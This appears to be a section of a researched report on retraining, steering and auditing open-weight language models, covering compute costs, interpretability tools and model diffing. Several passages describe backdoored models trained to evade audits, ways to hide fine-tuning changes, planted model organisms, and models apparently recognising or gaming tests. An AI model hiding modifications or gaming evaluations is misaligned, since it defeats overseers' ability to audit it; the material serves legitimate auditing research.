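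### Retraining DeepSeek R1

Fine-tuning stores a change in the weights, so the model keeps it without extra software. In February 2025 the AI search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a retrained version of DeepSeek's R1. When asked about subjects that China's government censors, the original often refused to answer or gave the government's position. eWeek reported one of Perplexity's examples, which concerned Taiwan's independence and Nvidia's share price.

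Perplexity started from about 300 censored topics and trained DeepSeek-R1 on 40,000 prompts, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*. Perplexity did not disclose where the answers to the prompts came from. Its model card, *R1 1776*, describes a test on more than 1,000 sensitive questions and reports that the new model reasons as well as the original. According to DeepLearning.AI's *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, the new model scored 79.8% on the AIME 2024 mathematics exam and the original scored 80.96%, with nearly identical results on other tests.

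Outside researchers confirmed part of this. *R1dacted* (2025) found no censored replies from R1 1776 on its test questions, but two other language models rated the factual accuracy of those replies at only 42% and 38%. AI judges make mistakes, but the result suggests that a model can stop refusing without becoming reliable.

*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) compared two copies of R1 1776 and found that a compressed 8-bit copy refused questions on ten groups of topics that the 16-bit copy answered. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's API had been running the compressed version, although the company had evaluated the uncompressed one during development. Customers therefore got a more censored model than the one Perplexity had tested. The company had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. The retraining may have changed many weights so slightly that rounding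 them undid some of its effect.

Microsoft also retrained R1, on 110,000 safety examples and about 350,000 multilingual ones, and claims in *MAI-DS-R1* that its version outperforms Perplexity's. The comparison was not independent, because Microsoft ran it itself, on 3,300 prompts in 11 languages, and used an internal language model to grade the quality of the answers.

People can also remove refusals of harmful requests from open models, which is why some developers look for safeguards that survive modification.

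### Comparing the routes

Fine-tuning can leave the original model file unchanged. Deng and colleagues trained their safety models with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. The developer can distribute the adapter separately or merge it into the model.

| Route | Compute | Skill | Persistence | Side effects | Does the weights file change? |
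|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering with averages | Running the model on example texts, then very little per reply | Some programming; choosing texts, layer and strength | Only while the software applies it | Strange or poor text at high strengths | No |
| Steering with an SAE | The same, plus training if no SAE exists for the model | The same, plus finding and testing a latent | Only while the software applies it | May change harmless behaviour that uses the same latent | No |
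| Activation capping | Many sample responses to find the direction and limit | The same as for averages, plus tuning the limit and range of layers | Only while the software applies it | No overall loss on four tests; little known beyond them | No |
| Fine-tuning with an adapter | Training a small number of new weights | Preparing data, training and testing | While the adapter is loaded, or for good once merged | Can change unrelated abilities | Only if merged |
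| Full fine-tuning | Training the whole model | The same as for an adapter, plus managing a larger training run | In every exact copy, though compression can undo some of it | Can change unrelated abilities | Yes |

Training an SAE on a small scale can take little compute. In *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B*, Kroonen (2026) trained one for a single layer in about four hours on one consumer graphics card, using a tenth as many tokens as Alibaba. Full fine-tuning of a model the size of R1 takes far more compute, and a large enough modification may also bring legal duties.

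### Why a matching checksum is not enough

Steering is practical in a commercial service. IBM's *A new way of debugging open-weight models* describes vLLM-Hook, a free add-on for vLLM, a program that companies use to run models for their customers. In IBM's example, a bank's assistant occasionally recommends a rival's product, and the bank's developers could use the add-on to trace the error and steer the model away from it. One of the tool's creators says this can be done at "almost no additional cost".

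The software that runs the model applies the steering, so the weights file doesn't change. People usually verify a file with a checksum, a short code calculated from its contents. If two files have the same checksum, they are almost certainly identical. But two services whose weights files have matching checksums can still give different answers, even if they also use the same instructions and filters.

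A checksum would have exposed the compressed copy of R1 1776, but only to someone with access to the file on Perplexity's servers. Saving the same numbers in another format also changes the checksum, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the model behaves differently. To find out whether a service steers its model, an outsider would have to inspect the software that runs it, or send the same prompts to the service and to an unmodified copy and compare the answers.

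## What it costs to analyse a large open model, and who can pay

Only someone who can run a model can compare a service built on it with an unmodified copy of the model. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates release, which makes a model's files available, from access, which depends on whether people can use them. It divides access into three parts: resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (the skills a user needs, and the interfaces and software that reduce that need) and utility (whether the system does something useful for that user, for example in their language).

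Whether a model's weights are released often doesn't determine who can use it. Anyone can download Llama 3.1 405B, but few people own a machine that can run it. GPT-4 was available to anyone with a browser even though OpenAI never released its weights.

Most users of open models can pay a host to run them. In early 2025, a million tokens of output from DeepSeek v3 cost $1.10 through the developer's own API, compared with $30 for GPT-4. Such services don't help an analyst much, because they don't expose the model's activations.

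### Fitting the model into memory

A large model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the memory of the chips that process them. These are usually graphics processing units (GPUs), and companies typically install eight to a server. Nvidia's H100 has 80 GB of memory, so a server of eight has 640 GB. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and at 4 bits, or half a byte, each they need more than two such servers can hold:

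$$2.8 \times 10^{12} \times 0.5 \text{ bytes} = 1.4 \text{ TB} \; > \; 2 \times 8 \times 80 \text{ GB} = 1.28 \text{ TB}$$

The mixture-of-experts design doesn't reduce this requirement, because the next token may need different experts and all of them have to be in memory.

Kimi K3's files take up 1.56 TB, but Solaiman and colleagues estimate that running a model takes about 20% more memory than its weights alone. That brings the total to 1.87 TB, which barely fits in the 1.92 TB of three servers. The table uses their early-2025 chip prices of $25,000 for an H100 and $32,000 for an H200 with 141 GB. The rows for Kimi K3 and the price of fine-tuning are calculated from their figures.

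| Task | Memory | Chips | Price of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running Llama 3.1 405B at 8 bits | 405 GB for the weights | 8 H100s | $200,000 |
| Running it at 16 bits, with texts of the maximum length | 933 GB | 12 H100s | $300,000 |
| Running DeepSeek v3 at 8 bits | About 670 GB for the weights | 8 H200s | $256,000 |
| Running Kimi K3 at 4 bits | 1.87 TB | 24 H100s or 16 H200s | $600,000 or $512,000 |
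| Fine-tuning all of Llama 3.1 405B | 3.25 TB | 41 H100s | About $1 million |

The servers, electricity and maintenance cost extra. The memory figure for DeepSeek v3 is also calculated, from its 671 billion parameters at one byte each. Solaiman and colleagues give 1.3 TB, but that would not fit on the eight H200s they recommend, so it is probably the size at 16 bits per parameter.

Storing the weights with fewer bits would reduce all these figures, but it would also change the activations slightly.

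### Renting by the hour

Outsiders can rent the chips instead of buying them. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026, an index of actual transactions with specialised cloud companies stood at $2.74 per chip-hour, while the preliminary median of 36 advertised offers was $3.53. Amazon's cloud service charged $5.97 per chip-hour for time reserved in advance, according to the October 2026 update of IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025). At the transaction price, the 24 chips for Kimi K3 cost about $66 an hour.

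Training an SAE takes activations from a great deal of text. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how the company, which sells research into models' internals, collected activations for 3 billion tokens from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters. The time this takes depends almost entirely on the software:

$$\frac{3 \times 10^9}{100 \text{ per second}} \approx 347 \text{ days}, \qquad \frac{3 \times 10^9}{30{,}000 \text{ per second}} \approx 28 \text{ hours}$$

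The slow speed is Goodfire's example of a naive approach. The company measured 14,000 tokens a second on one server with eight chips, so reaching the faster rate would require slightly more than two such servers. One server would finish the job in about 60 hours, or 476 chip-hours, and ten would finish it in six hours. Goodfire says a simpler method would take closer to a week on the same ten servers. The engineering therefore made the job nearly 30 times faster on equal hardware, a much smaller gain than the comparison with 347 days suggests.

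Storage is also a constraint. The activations from that one layer took up 33 TB after compression. Collecting them from all 93 layers of Kimi K3 would take about 3 petabytes, assuming the same size per token. Outsiders working on a model this large will therefore usually have to choose a few layers, whereas Google and Alibaba could cover every layer of their much smaller models.

For an NLA, the largest published cost is the reinforcement learning. On Gemma 3 27B it occupied 16 H100s for a day and a half, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report:

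$$16 \times 36 \text{ hours} = 576 \text{ chip-hours}, \qquad 576 \times \$2.74 \approx \$1{,}578$$

This leaves out the warm start, the summaries that Claude wrote for it, failed runs and wages. It also covers only one layer. An auditor who didn't know which layer to read and trained NLAs for ten would spend nearly $16,000.

Using an NLA on a large scale costs far more than training it, because the NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation. Ornn, which sells data on chip prices, estimates in *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* that running open-weight models on rented hardware costs $0.12 to $0.35 per million output tokens if the chips are always busy. At those rates, describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation costs less than $2, and describing all 3 billion tokens in Goodfire's collection would cost $180,000 to $525,000.

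Nobody has published the cost of an NLA for a model the size of Kimi K3, but the memory needed for training gives a rough lower limit. Full fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B takes about 8 bytes per parameter. At that rate, training one copy of Kimi K3 would take 22.4 TB, the memory of 280 H100s. An NLA has two parts, and both start as copies of the target model. Training only a small adapter would take less memory, though it might not work as well.

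| Job | Chip-hours | At $2.74 | At $3.53 | At $5.97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping Kimi K3 loaded for one day | 576 | $1,600 | $2,000 | $3,400 |
| Collecting 3 billion activations from Kimi K2 Thinking | 476 | $1,300 | $1,700 | $2,800 |
| Reinforcement learning for an NLA on Gemma 3 27B | 576 | $1,600 | $2,000 | $3,400 |
| Fully training one copy of Kimi K3 for one day | 6,720 | $18,400 | $23,700 | $40,100 |

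Goodfire doesn't name its chips, so the second row assumes that H100s would run at the same speed. A modest research grant could pay for the first three jobs. Each costs less than a month's salary for an engineer able to set them up.

Even groups with enough money may not be able to get the chips they need. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that cloud companies had no chips of any type left to rent on demand in early 2026, and that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Rental prices have risen faster for chips with more memory, which suit the largest models best. From January to October 2026, they rose 35% for the H100 and 160% for the H200, according to figures from the investment firm a16z in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

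### Sharing one loaded model

Much of the cost of a large model comes from keeping it in memory, even when nobody is using it. A research group that rents 24 chips to run a few short experiments pays mostly for idle time. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service with funding from the US National Science Foundation, avoids this by loading a model once and letting many researchers share it.

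Its companion is NNsight, a free programming library. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates it on Llama 3.1 8B with the prompt "The truth is the". The researcher writes a few lines of code on her own computer, which does not need to hold the weights. The code sets three numbers to 10 inside the feed-forward network of layer 16 and requests the model's output. NNsight records these steps as a graph of operations instead of running them immediately. It sends the graph to NDIF, which performs each operation when the model reaches the right layer. NDIF then returns only the results the researcher asked to save, which in this case show that the model's next word is "lie".

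Users can share a model safely only if one user's changes don't affect anyone else's results. NDIF therefore accepts only approved operations and prevents users from altering the shared weights, although they can simulate such a change for their own experiment. Activations stay on the server unless the user requests them. Petals, an older system, spreads a model across volunteers' machines and has to send activations to the user and back for every edit. It matched NDIF at ordinary text processing but was much slower when an experiment changed the activations.

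The time savings grow with the size of the model. On a rented server, loading time rose almost in proportion to the number of parameters, while NDIF already had the models loaded. Sending a request over the network added a roughly constant delay, and NDIF was faster overall for models of about 3 billion parameters or more. The largest model tested had 66 billion parameters, so the tests don't show how well the service handles a model as large as Kimi K3. Users can work only with the models NDIF chooses to load, and it has no access to closed models such as Claude.

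### Faster software for private hardware

An analyst who owns or rents chips needs software that is fast and exposes the model's activations. Fast programs such as vLLM and SGLang merge requests from many users and split long texts into pieces to keep every chip busy, which makes it hard to match each activation to its word and text. Researchers have often used Hugging Face's Transformers library instead, which is easier to modify but much slower.

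Goodfire modified SGLang to copy each activation to a reserved area of the chip's memory, so the model can keep running. A separate process moves the copies to ordinary memory, and another groups them by the text they came from and saves them to disk. The work was easier because Goodfire needed activations only for existing text, which a model can process many tokens at a time. Generating new text is slower because each token depends on the one before. The same modifications later let Goodfire steer Kimi K2 Thinking while it was reasoning.

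Britain's AISI has released vLLM-Lens, a free add-on for vLLM that can record activations, run probes and steer models. When its developers recorded one layer of a 30-billion-parameter model during 1,000 replies, vLLM-Lens was about 8 times as fast as Transformers and only 20% slower than vLLM without recording. It was also over 10 times as fast as NNsight's own vLLM version, though the developers expect an update to NNsight to close that gap. In another test, vLLM-Lens ran three lie-detection probes on 371 conversations with Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, in under four and a half minutes. On 16 H100s, that is about 1.2 chip-hours, or $3 at the transaction price. The developers wanted to study such large models because researchers had found signs that Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 recognised or gamed tests, and had not found these signs in smaller models.

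Neuronpedia released interp-engine in August 2026. *Introducing* (Lin, 2026) reports that, on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, interp-engine processes over 40 times as much text per second as Transformers and runs the Jacobian lens about 7 times as fast. It offers 34 standard places to read or change activations, while vLLM-Lens is limited to the residual stream. Interp-engine also includes a calculator that recommends chips for a given model. The team has checked its output against other tools on more than 50 models.

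IBM's vLLM-Hook has a similar purpose, but IBM gives no measured speeds for it. The speeds for the other tools come from their own developers, who tested them on different models and tasks, so the figures shouldn't be used to rank the tools. By all these measurements, though, an analyst using Transformers pays for several times more chip time than necessary.

### Which models researchers study

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 papers on the internals of open-weight models to see whether researchers were keeping up with the largest ones. They started from the 411 works cited in a 2024 review and recorded the largest model in each relevant paper, along with its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives 25% because each question has four options. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40%.

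The models in these papers were also much smaller than the ones developers were releasing. In 2019 and 2020 the median released model was 2.7 times the size of the median studied one, and in 2024 it was 10.3 times. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe this as a growing gap, but the ratio varied erratically in the years between, from 4.8 to 67.7.

The survey shows what researchers studied but not why. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggest that engineering and infrastructure may explain the gap, because it persisted after better open models became available. Some researchers may simply have preferred small models, which are quicker to experiment on and have more earlier work to build on. The survey predates the faster tools of 2026, so the share may have changed since.

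### Who can do what

The effect of these obstacles varies greatly between kinds of organisation. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues consider models of up to 70 billion parameters manageable for a laboratory with high-end chips, and larger models much harder. The table combines that threshold with the costs above.

| Actor | What it can realistically do | Documented example |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Use free websites; train an SAE for one layer of a small model | Kroonen's SAE for Qwen 3.5 9B, trained on one consumer graphics card |
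| University groups | Analyse models of up to about 70 billion parameters; reach larger ones through a shared service | The Northeastern University group that led the work on NNsight |
| Shared public facilities | Load large models once for many research groups | NDIF, which runs mainly on the DeltaAI system at an American supercomputing centre |
| Interpretability companies | Build tools for models with a trillion parameters | Goodfire's SAE for Kimi K2 Thinking |
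| Government institutes | Analyse the largest open models and publish software for doing so | AISI's tests of probes on Kimi K2.5 |
| Product companies | Inspect, steer or retrain the models they sell | Perplexity's R1 1776; the start-up KRNEL, which uses vLLM-Hook |
| States | Pay for all of the above, on any open-weight model | No public example outside institutes such as AISI |

Intelligence agencies have little reason to publish such work, so the lack of a public example says almost nothing about whether they do it.

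The biggest practical difference between groups is whether they can keep a trillion-parameter model running. Goodfire and AISI can, but most universities probably can't unless a shared service hosts the model they need. Skill matters as much as money. A university could afford the $1,300 for Goodfire's collection of activations but might have nobody able to modify SGLang, so free software like vLLM-Lens could widen access more than a fall in chip prices would.

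### Who supplies the ready-made tools

Most analysts start with tools trained by others, and three companies have published many of the main ones. Google's Gemma Scope 2 covers models with up to 27 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen-Scope covers models with up to 35 billion, although the largest Qwen3.5 model has 397 billion. Anthropic chose the open models for its NLAs, and the larger of the two on Neuronpedia is Llama 3.3 70B. None of these tools covers Kimi K3, which is 40 times the size of Llama 3.3 70B.

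This limits how independent an outside analysis can be. An auditor who studies Gemma with Gemma Scope relies on a dictionary from Google, which also built the model. Google chose the dictionary's training text, the number of latents and the layers that got the widest selection of SAEs. If a dictionary misses a rare concept, an auditor who uses nothing else will miss it too. There is no evidence that Google or Alibaba has left anything out on purpose, and the limits of SAEs would cause gaps in any case. Alibaba's licence also restricts what people may do with its SAEs.

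Anthropic has a different kind of influence, because it didn't build the models its public NLAs describe. Claude, a closed model, writes the summaries for the warm start, and their style of short paragraphs under bold headings persists through the rest of the training. Anyone who wanted an NLA free of Claude's influence would have to generate new summaries with another model and repeat the training.

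Open weights let outsiders avoid this dependence, but at a price. Anyone can train a second dictionary on different text and check whether it leads to the same conclusions. The Jacobian lens costs less. Chalnev's independent version of NLAs shows that people outside Anthropic can use that method too. An independent check costs thousands of dollars for a model of around 30 billion parameters. There is little published tooling to check against for the largest models, and an outsider has to do most of the work from scratch.

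Hostile actors with the same budget get the same access. Solaiman and colleagues write, "Malicious actors have equal access to open tools." They note that laypeople would have to learn a good deal before mounting a sophisticated attack, but that free courses and software help attackers learn too. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues warn that making a model's internals easier to study could help people exploit its weaknesses. NDIF authorises its users and tracks what they run, so it could turn a suspicious user away. But its server software is free to download, and someone who rents chips can run it without NDIF.

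## Whether findings about a base model hold for the product built on it

An analysis of an open-weight model describes the files the developer published, but most people use products, whose makers may have retrained the model and connected it to other software. Suppose a start-up fine-tunes Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions about money and sells the result as an app. Some of the fine-tuning examples recommended reckless investments, and an outside analyst wants to know whether the app does the same. How she can investigate depends on what is public.

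| What is public | What the analyst can do | What she can't establish that way |
|---|---|---|
| The fine-tuned weights and the base | Compare the activations of the two models, and reuse tools made for the base | How the app's other software changes the answers |
| Only the base | Analyse the base, and compare its answers with the app's | What the fine-tuning changed inside the model |
| Neither the fine-tuned weights nor the name of the base | Compare the app's answers with those of likely bases | The base, with certainty |
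| No weights, because the app runs on a closed model | Compare versions of the app, and look for the same behaviour in open models | Why the closed model behaves as it does |

Researchers trained a model much like this one by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on risky financial advice. It began to behave badly in other areas too, an effect called emergent misalignment. Researchers use models with deliberately planted flaws, called model organisms, to test whether their methods can find the flaws.

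### Reusing tools made for the base

An analyst with the fine-tuned weights can first check whether existing tools still work. For an SAE, the usual test is to replace the fine-tuned model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measure the increase in cross-entropy. Lieberum and colleagues did this with 1,024 replies from the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and found that SAEs made for the pretrained version did almost as well as those trained on the chat version.

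*Llama Scope* (2024) reports that an SAE for the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B raised cross-entropy by 0.162 in that model and by 0.090 in the chat version. The paper attributes the smaller increase to the chat tasks being less sensitive to reconstruction errors, so the difference doesn't mean that the SAE fits the chat version better.

A tool can also transfer well without being very good. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), an SAE for Gemma 2 2B raised cross-entropy by 0.863 in the pretrained model and 0.886 in the chat version. The two figures are close, and the paper counts this as successful transfer. But an increase of 0.863 lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct next token by about 58%, so the SAE loses a lot of information in both models.

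Transfer can fail when further training changes a model a lot. SAEs for the first generation of Gemma 2B did not work on its chat version, whose weights differ from the original's by an unusually large amount. Transfer can also depend on the layer. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested Dream 7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. SAEs transferred to the chat version at five of the six layers tested, but not at the deepest.

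Blasi Núñez and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning moves activations, and what this does to a natural language autoencoder (NLA):

$$\text{activation shift} = \frac{\text{MSE}(h_{\text{fine-tuned}},\, h_{\text{original}})}{\sigma^2}$$

MSE is the mean squared difference between the two models' activations for the same token, after rescaling both to the same length. The variance $\sigma^2$ measures how much the original model's activations differ between ordinary prompts. A shift of 1 therefore means fine-tuning moved the activation about as far as a change of prompt typically would. For each of four models, the team tested 20 versions fine-tuned to conceal a secret word in a game of Taboo. The table gives the median shift and the average change in the fraction of variance explained (FVE).

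| Original model | Shift on ordinary prompts | Shift on Taboo prompts | FVE change on ordinary prompts | FVE change on Taboo prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.088 | 0.300 | +0.091 | +0.101 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.097 | 0.263 | +0.045 | −0.019 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.101 | 0.516 | +0.048 | −0.045 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.177 | 0.720 | −0.075 | −0.309 |

The shift was about three to five times larger on prompts about the game. A tool can therefore pass a test on ordinary text and still fail on the subject the company trained the model for. The figures for Gemma 2 2B came from general web text, so they don't rule out such a failure. An analyst studying the finance app should test her tools on questions about money.

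The original NLA worked less well on models that had undergone heavier further training. It was unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder, which Alibaba made by training Qwen2.5 on more than 5.5 trillion additional tokens, many of them code.

Even when an SAE reconstructs a fine-tuned model's activations well, its labels may be out of date. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues propose that the directions in the dictionary remain relevant after fine-tuning but that the model uses them differently. If so, a latent with a well-tested label in the base model might need a new label in the derivative. Training the SAE further on the derivative's replies can help, as Google DeepMind did for Gemma 3. McDougall and colleagues say that this usually doesn't require replacing many latents.

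Fewer figures are available for probes and steering directions. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that some directions for behaviour stay the same through chat training, and that fine-tuning leaves the weights close to their old values and mostly adjusts abilities the model already had. Transfer can also go the other way, as in The Assistant Axis, where a direction found in chat models also affected their pretrained versions.

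If two models represent concepts along different directions, an analyst can train a simple mapping from one model's activations to the other's. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) used this method to move probes and steering vectors between models with little loss of performance. Initializing a large model's SAE from a smaller model's SAE also reduced training compute by up to 50%.

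### Comparing the two models

An analyst with both sets of weights can also look directly for what fine-tuning changed, an approach called model diffing. She runs the base and the derivative on the same text and subtracts one set of activations from the other:

$$\bar{\delta} = \mathbb{E}\,[h_{\text{fine-tuned}} - h_{\text{base}}]$$

Minder and colleagues averaged this difference over 10,000 samples of ordinary text unrelated to the fine-tuning, at the middle layer and separately for each of the first five tokens. They read the difference with the logit lens and with Patchscope, which inserts a vector into a prompt of repeated words and records the model's next word. For the model trained on risky financial advice, the top words included "stocks", "options" and "investments". When they steered that model with the difference, it answered an unrelated writing request by promoting high-growth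 stocks.

To test whether these clues help an auditor, the team gave them to an AI agent and asked it to describe the aim of the fine-tuning. The agent could also send a limited number of prompts to both the base and the fine-tuned model. The test covered 33 model organisms, and another model graded each description from 1 to 5.

| Agent's information | Prompts allowed | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
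|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| The models' answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

A grade of 2 required only a broad idea of the training, such as recognising that a model trained on false claims about baking had something to do with baking. The analyst already knows that the finance app is about finance, so the success rates for a grade of 4 are more relevant to her.

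Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document shares a subject, a model can improve its predictions by representing that subject whatever the text. To test this, they took the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along the difference and replaced it with the base model's values. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse, while predictions on ordinary text improved in two of the three models.

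This explanation also points to the method's main weakness, which is that it works less well on the varied data companies often train on. When the team added one ordinary document for every fine-tuning document, no agent achieved an average grade above 2. The broad training used to make chat models left little or no trace. The method could therefore reveal a lot about an app trained only on reckless financial advice but easily miss a few such examples in a large, varied dataset.

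### Later methods and deliberate hiding

A later method does better with mixed data and doesn't use activations at all. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the scores that two models give to each possible next token. For token $v$ after text $x$, the difference is:

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{base}}(x)$$

Here $\ell$ is a token's score before it is converted into a probability. With the recommended settings, the method takes the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary texts and lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each position. It then counts how often each token appears on these lists. The method can detect a word that fine-tuning made slightly more likely, even if the model never writes it. It outperformed activation differences at every mixture tested, up to two ordinary documents per fine-tuning document.

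Diff Mining needs the scores of every possible token from both models, so it doesn't work through an ordinary commercial API.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues compared other methods on the finance model and two more model organisms based on Qwen2.5-7B, one trained on bad medical advice and one on dangerous advice about extreme sports. They used the same 1-to-5 scale.

| Agent's information | Finance model | Average of all three |
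|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, read as Minder and colleagues did | 4.20 | 3.55 |
| Answers from an activation oracle | 4.73 | 3.18 |
| Descriptions from an NLA | 2.93 | 2.67 |
| Up to five prompts to both models | 1.93 | 1.80 |

The NLA did worse partly because its descriptions usually began with the genre of a text, such as "Blog-style article tone", and mentioned the subject of the fine-tuning only in passing. The agent mistook the repeated genre labels for the main finding. In a separate test with the Taboo models, further training NLAs on activation differences raised the share of descriptions that named the secret word from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 5.9% to 10.0% for Gemma 3 12B.

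Diffing can also wrongly attribute a concept to fine-tuning when the base model already had it. Some researchers use crosscoders to learn one dictionary for both models, then look for latents that appear only in the derivative. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) shows that the sparsity penalty can make a shared concept look new to the derivative.

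Someone who expects an audit can also hide a change. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes backdoored models whose training penalised any departure from the base model on ordinary text. This made comparing activations or output scores unreliable, because both methods rely on differences that appear on such text. Comparing the weights still worked, but other changes, such as reordering the model's hidden units, could defeat that method, so no single method withstood both kinds of evasion.

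The paper also used control models trained on the same prompts with normal answers. Some signals that had looked like evidence of a backdoor appeared in the controls too, so they came from fine-tuning in general. An analyst who compares a suspect model only with its base can't tell these signals from ones caused by a backdoor.

### When only the base is public

If a start-up keeps its app's fine-tuned weights private, nobody outside the company can read the app's activations. An analyst can study the base model with every available tool, but her findings are only hypotheses about the app. The base model's knowledge and skills probably survive light fine-tuning. Its behaviour is less certain to survive. Perplexity, for example, removed most of R1's censorship with 40,000 training prompts.

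She can test her hypotheses by comparing answers. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) sent 1,000 prompts from real chatbot users to two models. A language model listed the differences between each pair of answers, software grouped similar differences, and a language model summarised each group as a hypothesis. Another model then checked the hypotheses on 500 new prompts.

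For the finance model, the method correctly reported that fine-tuning had led to unethical, dangerous or harmful advice. That description applied to only 17 of the 500 new prompts (3.4%), but in all 17 it identified the right model. The method also found that the fine-tuned model's answers were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens against 496.

The rarity of the bad advice may help explain why the agent with five prompts did so poorly on the same kind of model. If it had chosen prompts at random from a similar set, its chance of seeing the problem at least once would have been:

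$$1 - (1 - 0.034)^5 \approx 16\%$$

The agent could choose more revealing questions, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that an analyst without the weights should send many varied prompts before concluding that an app is safe.

Kempf and colleagues also tested a version of Gemma 2 9B that researchers had trained to assume its user was a woman. The comparison missed this change because the assumption never showed in the model's answers to the 1,000 prompts. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed it.

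### Identifying an undisclosed base

If someone publishes a derivative's weights without naming the parent, an analyst can compare them with those of likely parents. Light fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, so most matrices should closely match the parent's. Separately trained models start from different random weights, so their matrices shouldn't match closely, even if the models have the same design.

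Reordering a model's hidden units can hide a match between two models' weights, because it moves the weights to new positions without changing the model's output. A good test has to find the original order or compare quantities that don't depend on the order.

If only the product's answers are available, the analyst can send the same prompts to the product and to the candidates and look for unusual phrases or mistakes that they share. This evidence is weaker because a model can acquire such traits from another model without sharing its weights. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B is built on Llama, but its style could suggest that its base is R1.

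A test's error rates matter more as the number of candidates grows. Suppose a test correctly flags the real base 90% of the time and wrongly flags any other model 5% of the time. If there are 40 candidates and one is the real base, the share of flagged models that are correct is about:

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 39 \times 0.05} \approx 32\%$$

With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the share would be about 96%. These rates are invented for illustration, and real ones would depend on the models tested. Telling Qwen from Llama is easier than telling two versions of Qwen apart.

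*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) includes provenance, the study of where models come from, among the areas that still need technical work. Even a correct match between a product and its base model identifies only the base, and someone who modified the model later may have introduced the flaw found in the product.

### Reproducing findings from closed models

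If the app runs on a closed model, the analyst can still compare versions to see what changed, but not why. Kempf and colleagues compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found undocumented changes. The share of answers containing tables rose from 0.7% in the stable version to 13.9% in the preview, and the share containing formatted equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1%.

Outsiders who want to study what causes a closed model's behaviour can try to reproduce it in an open model. OpenAI researchers found SAE latents in GPT-4o, a closed model, that control emergent misalignment, including one that represents a "misaligned persona". Arditi and Chen reproduced the result in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, according to Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*. Their SAEs cover seven layers of each model, and visitors to Neuronpedia can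 use them to steer the Llama model.

The reproduction is good evidence that the effect isn't limited to GPT-4o or to OpenAI's private data. It doesn't show that the latents in Llama and GPT-4o have exactly the same function, because the SAEs were trained separately on different models. It also can't show how often a product based on GPT-4o behaves badly. If the reproduction had failed, it might have been only because the open models were too small.

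Researchers have also rebuilt Anthropic's misaligned model, the one with 52 planted beliefs about reward models, on the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. Kocher and colleagues tested Diff Mining on this copy and found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs, such as "chocolate" for the belief about recipes. Words for colours, which relate to a belief about answers in Spanish, appeared only when the team used Spanish or multilingual text.

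The team already had a list of beliefs to match the tokens against. An auditor without the list might see "aluminum", "copper" and "atomic" and still not guess that the model adds atomic numbers to its answers. Others can use the open copy to check such methods, but not to check Anthropic's own audit results.

### What the weights never reveal

Even if the start-up published its fine-tuned weights, an analysis of them would not fully describe the app, because other parts of a deployed system can change its answers or decide which model produces them.

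| Part of the system | Possible effect in the finance app | What a user might notice |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt (the provider's standing instructions) | Recommends the start-up's own funds | The model run alone doesn't favour those funds |
| Filters | Block a reckless recommendation after the model writes it | Refusals with identical wording |
| Retrieval (looking up documents and adding them to the prompt) | Bases advice on an outdated price list | Details that the model could not have learned in training |
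| Tools | Let the model place trades, so that a mistake costs money directly | Actions outside the conversation |
| Routing | Sends simple questions to a cheaper model | Abrupt changes in speed or quality |
| Steering | Makes every answer more cautious | A consistent change in tone, which could also come from the prompt or fine-tuning |

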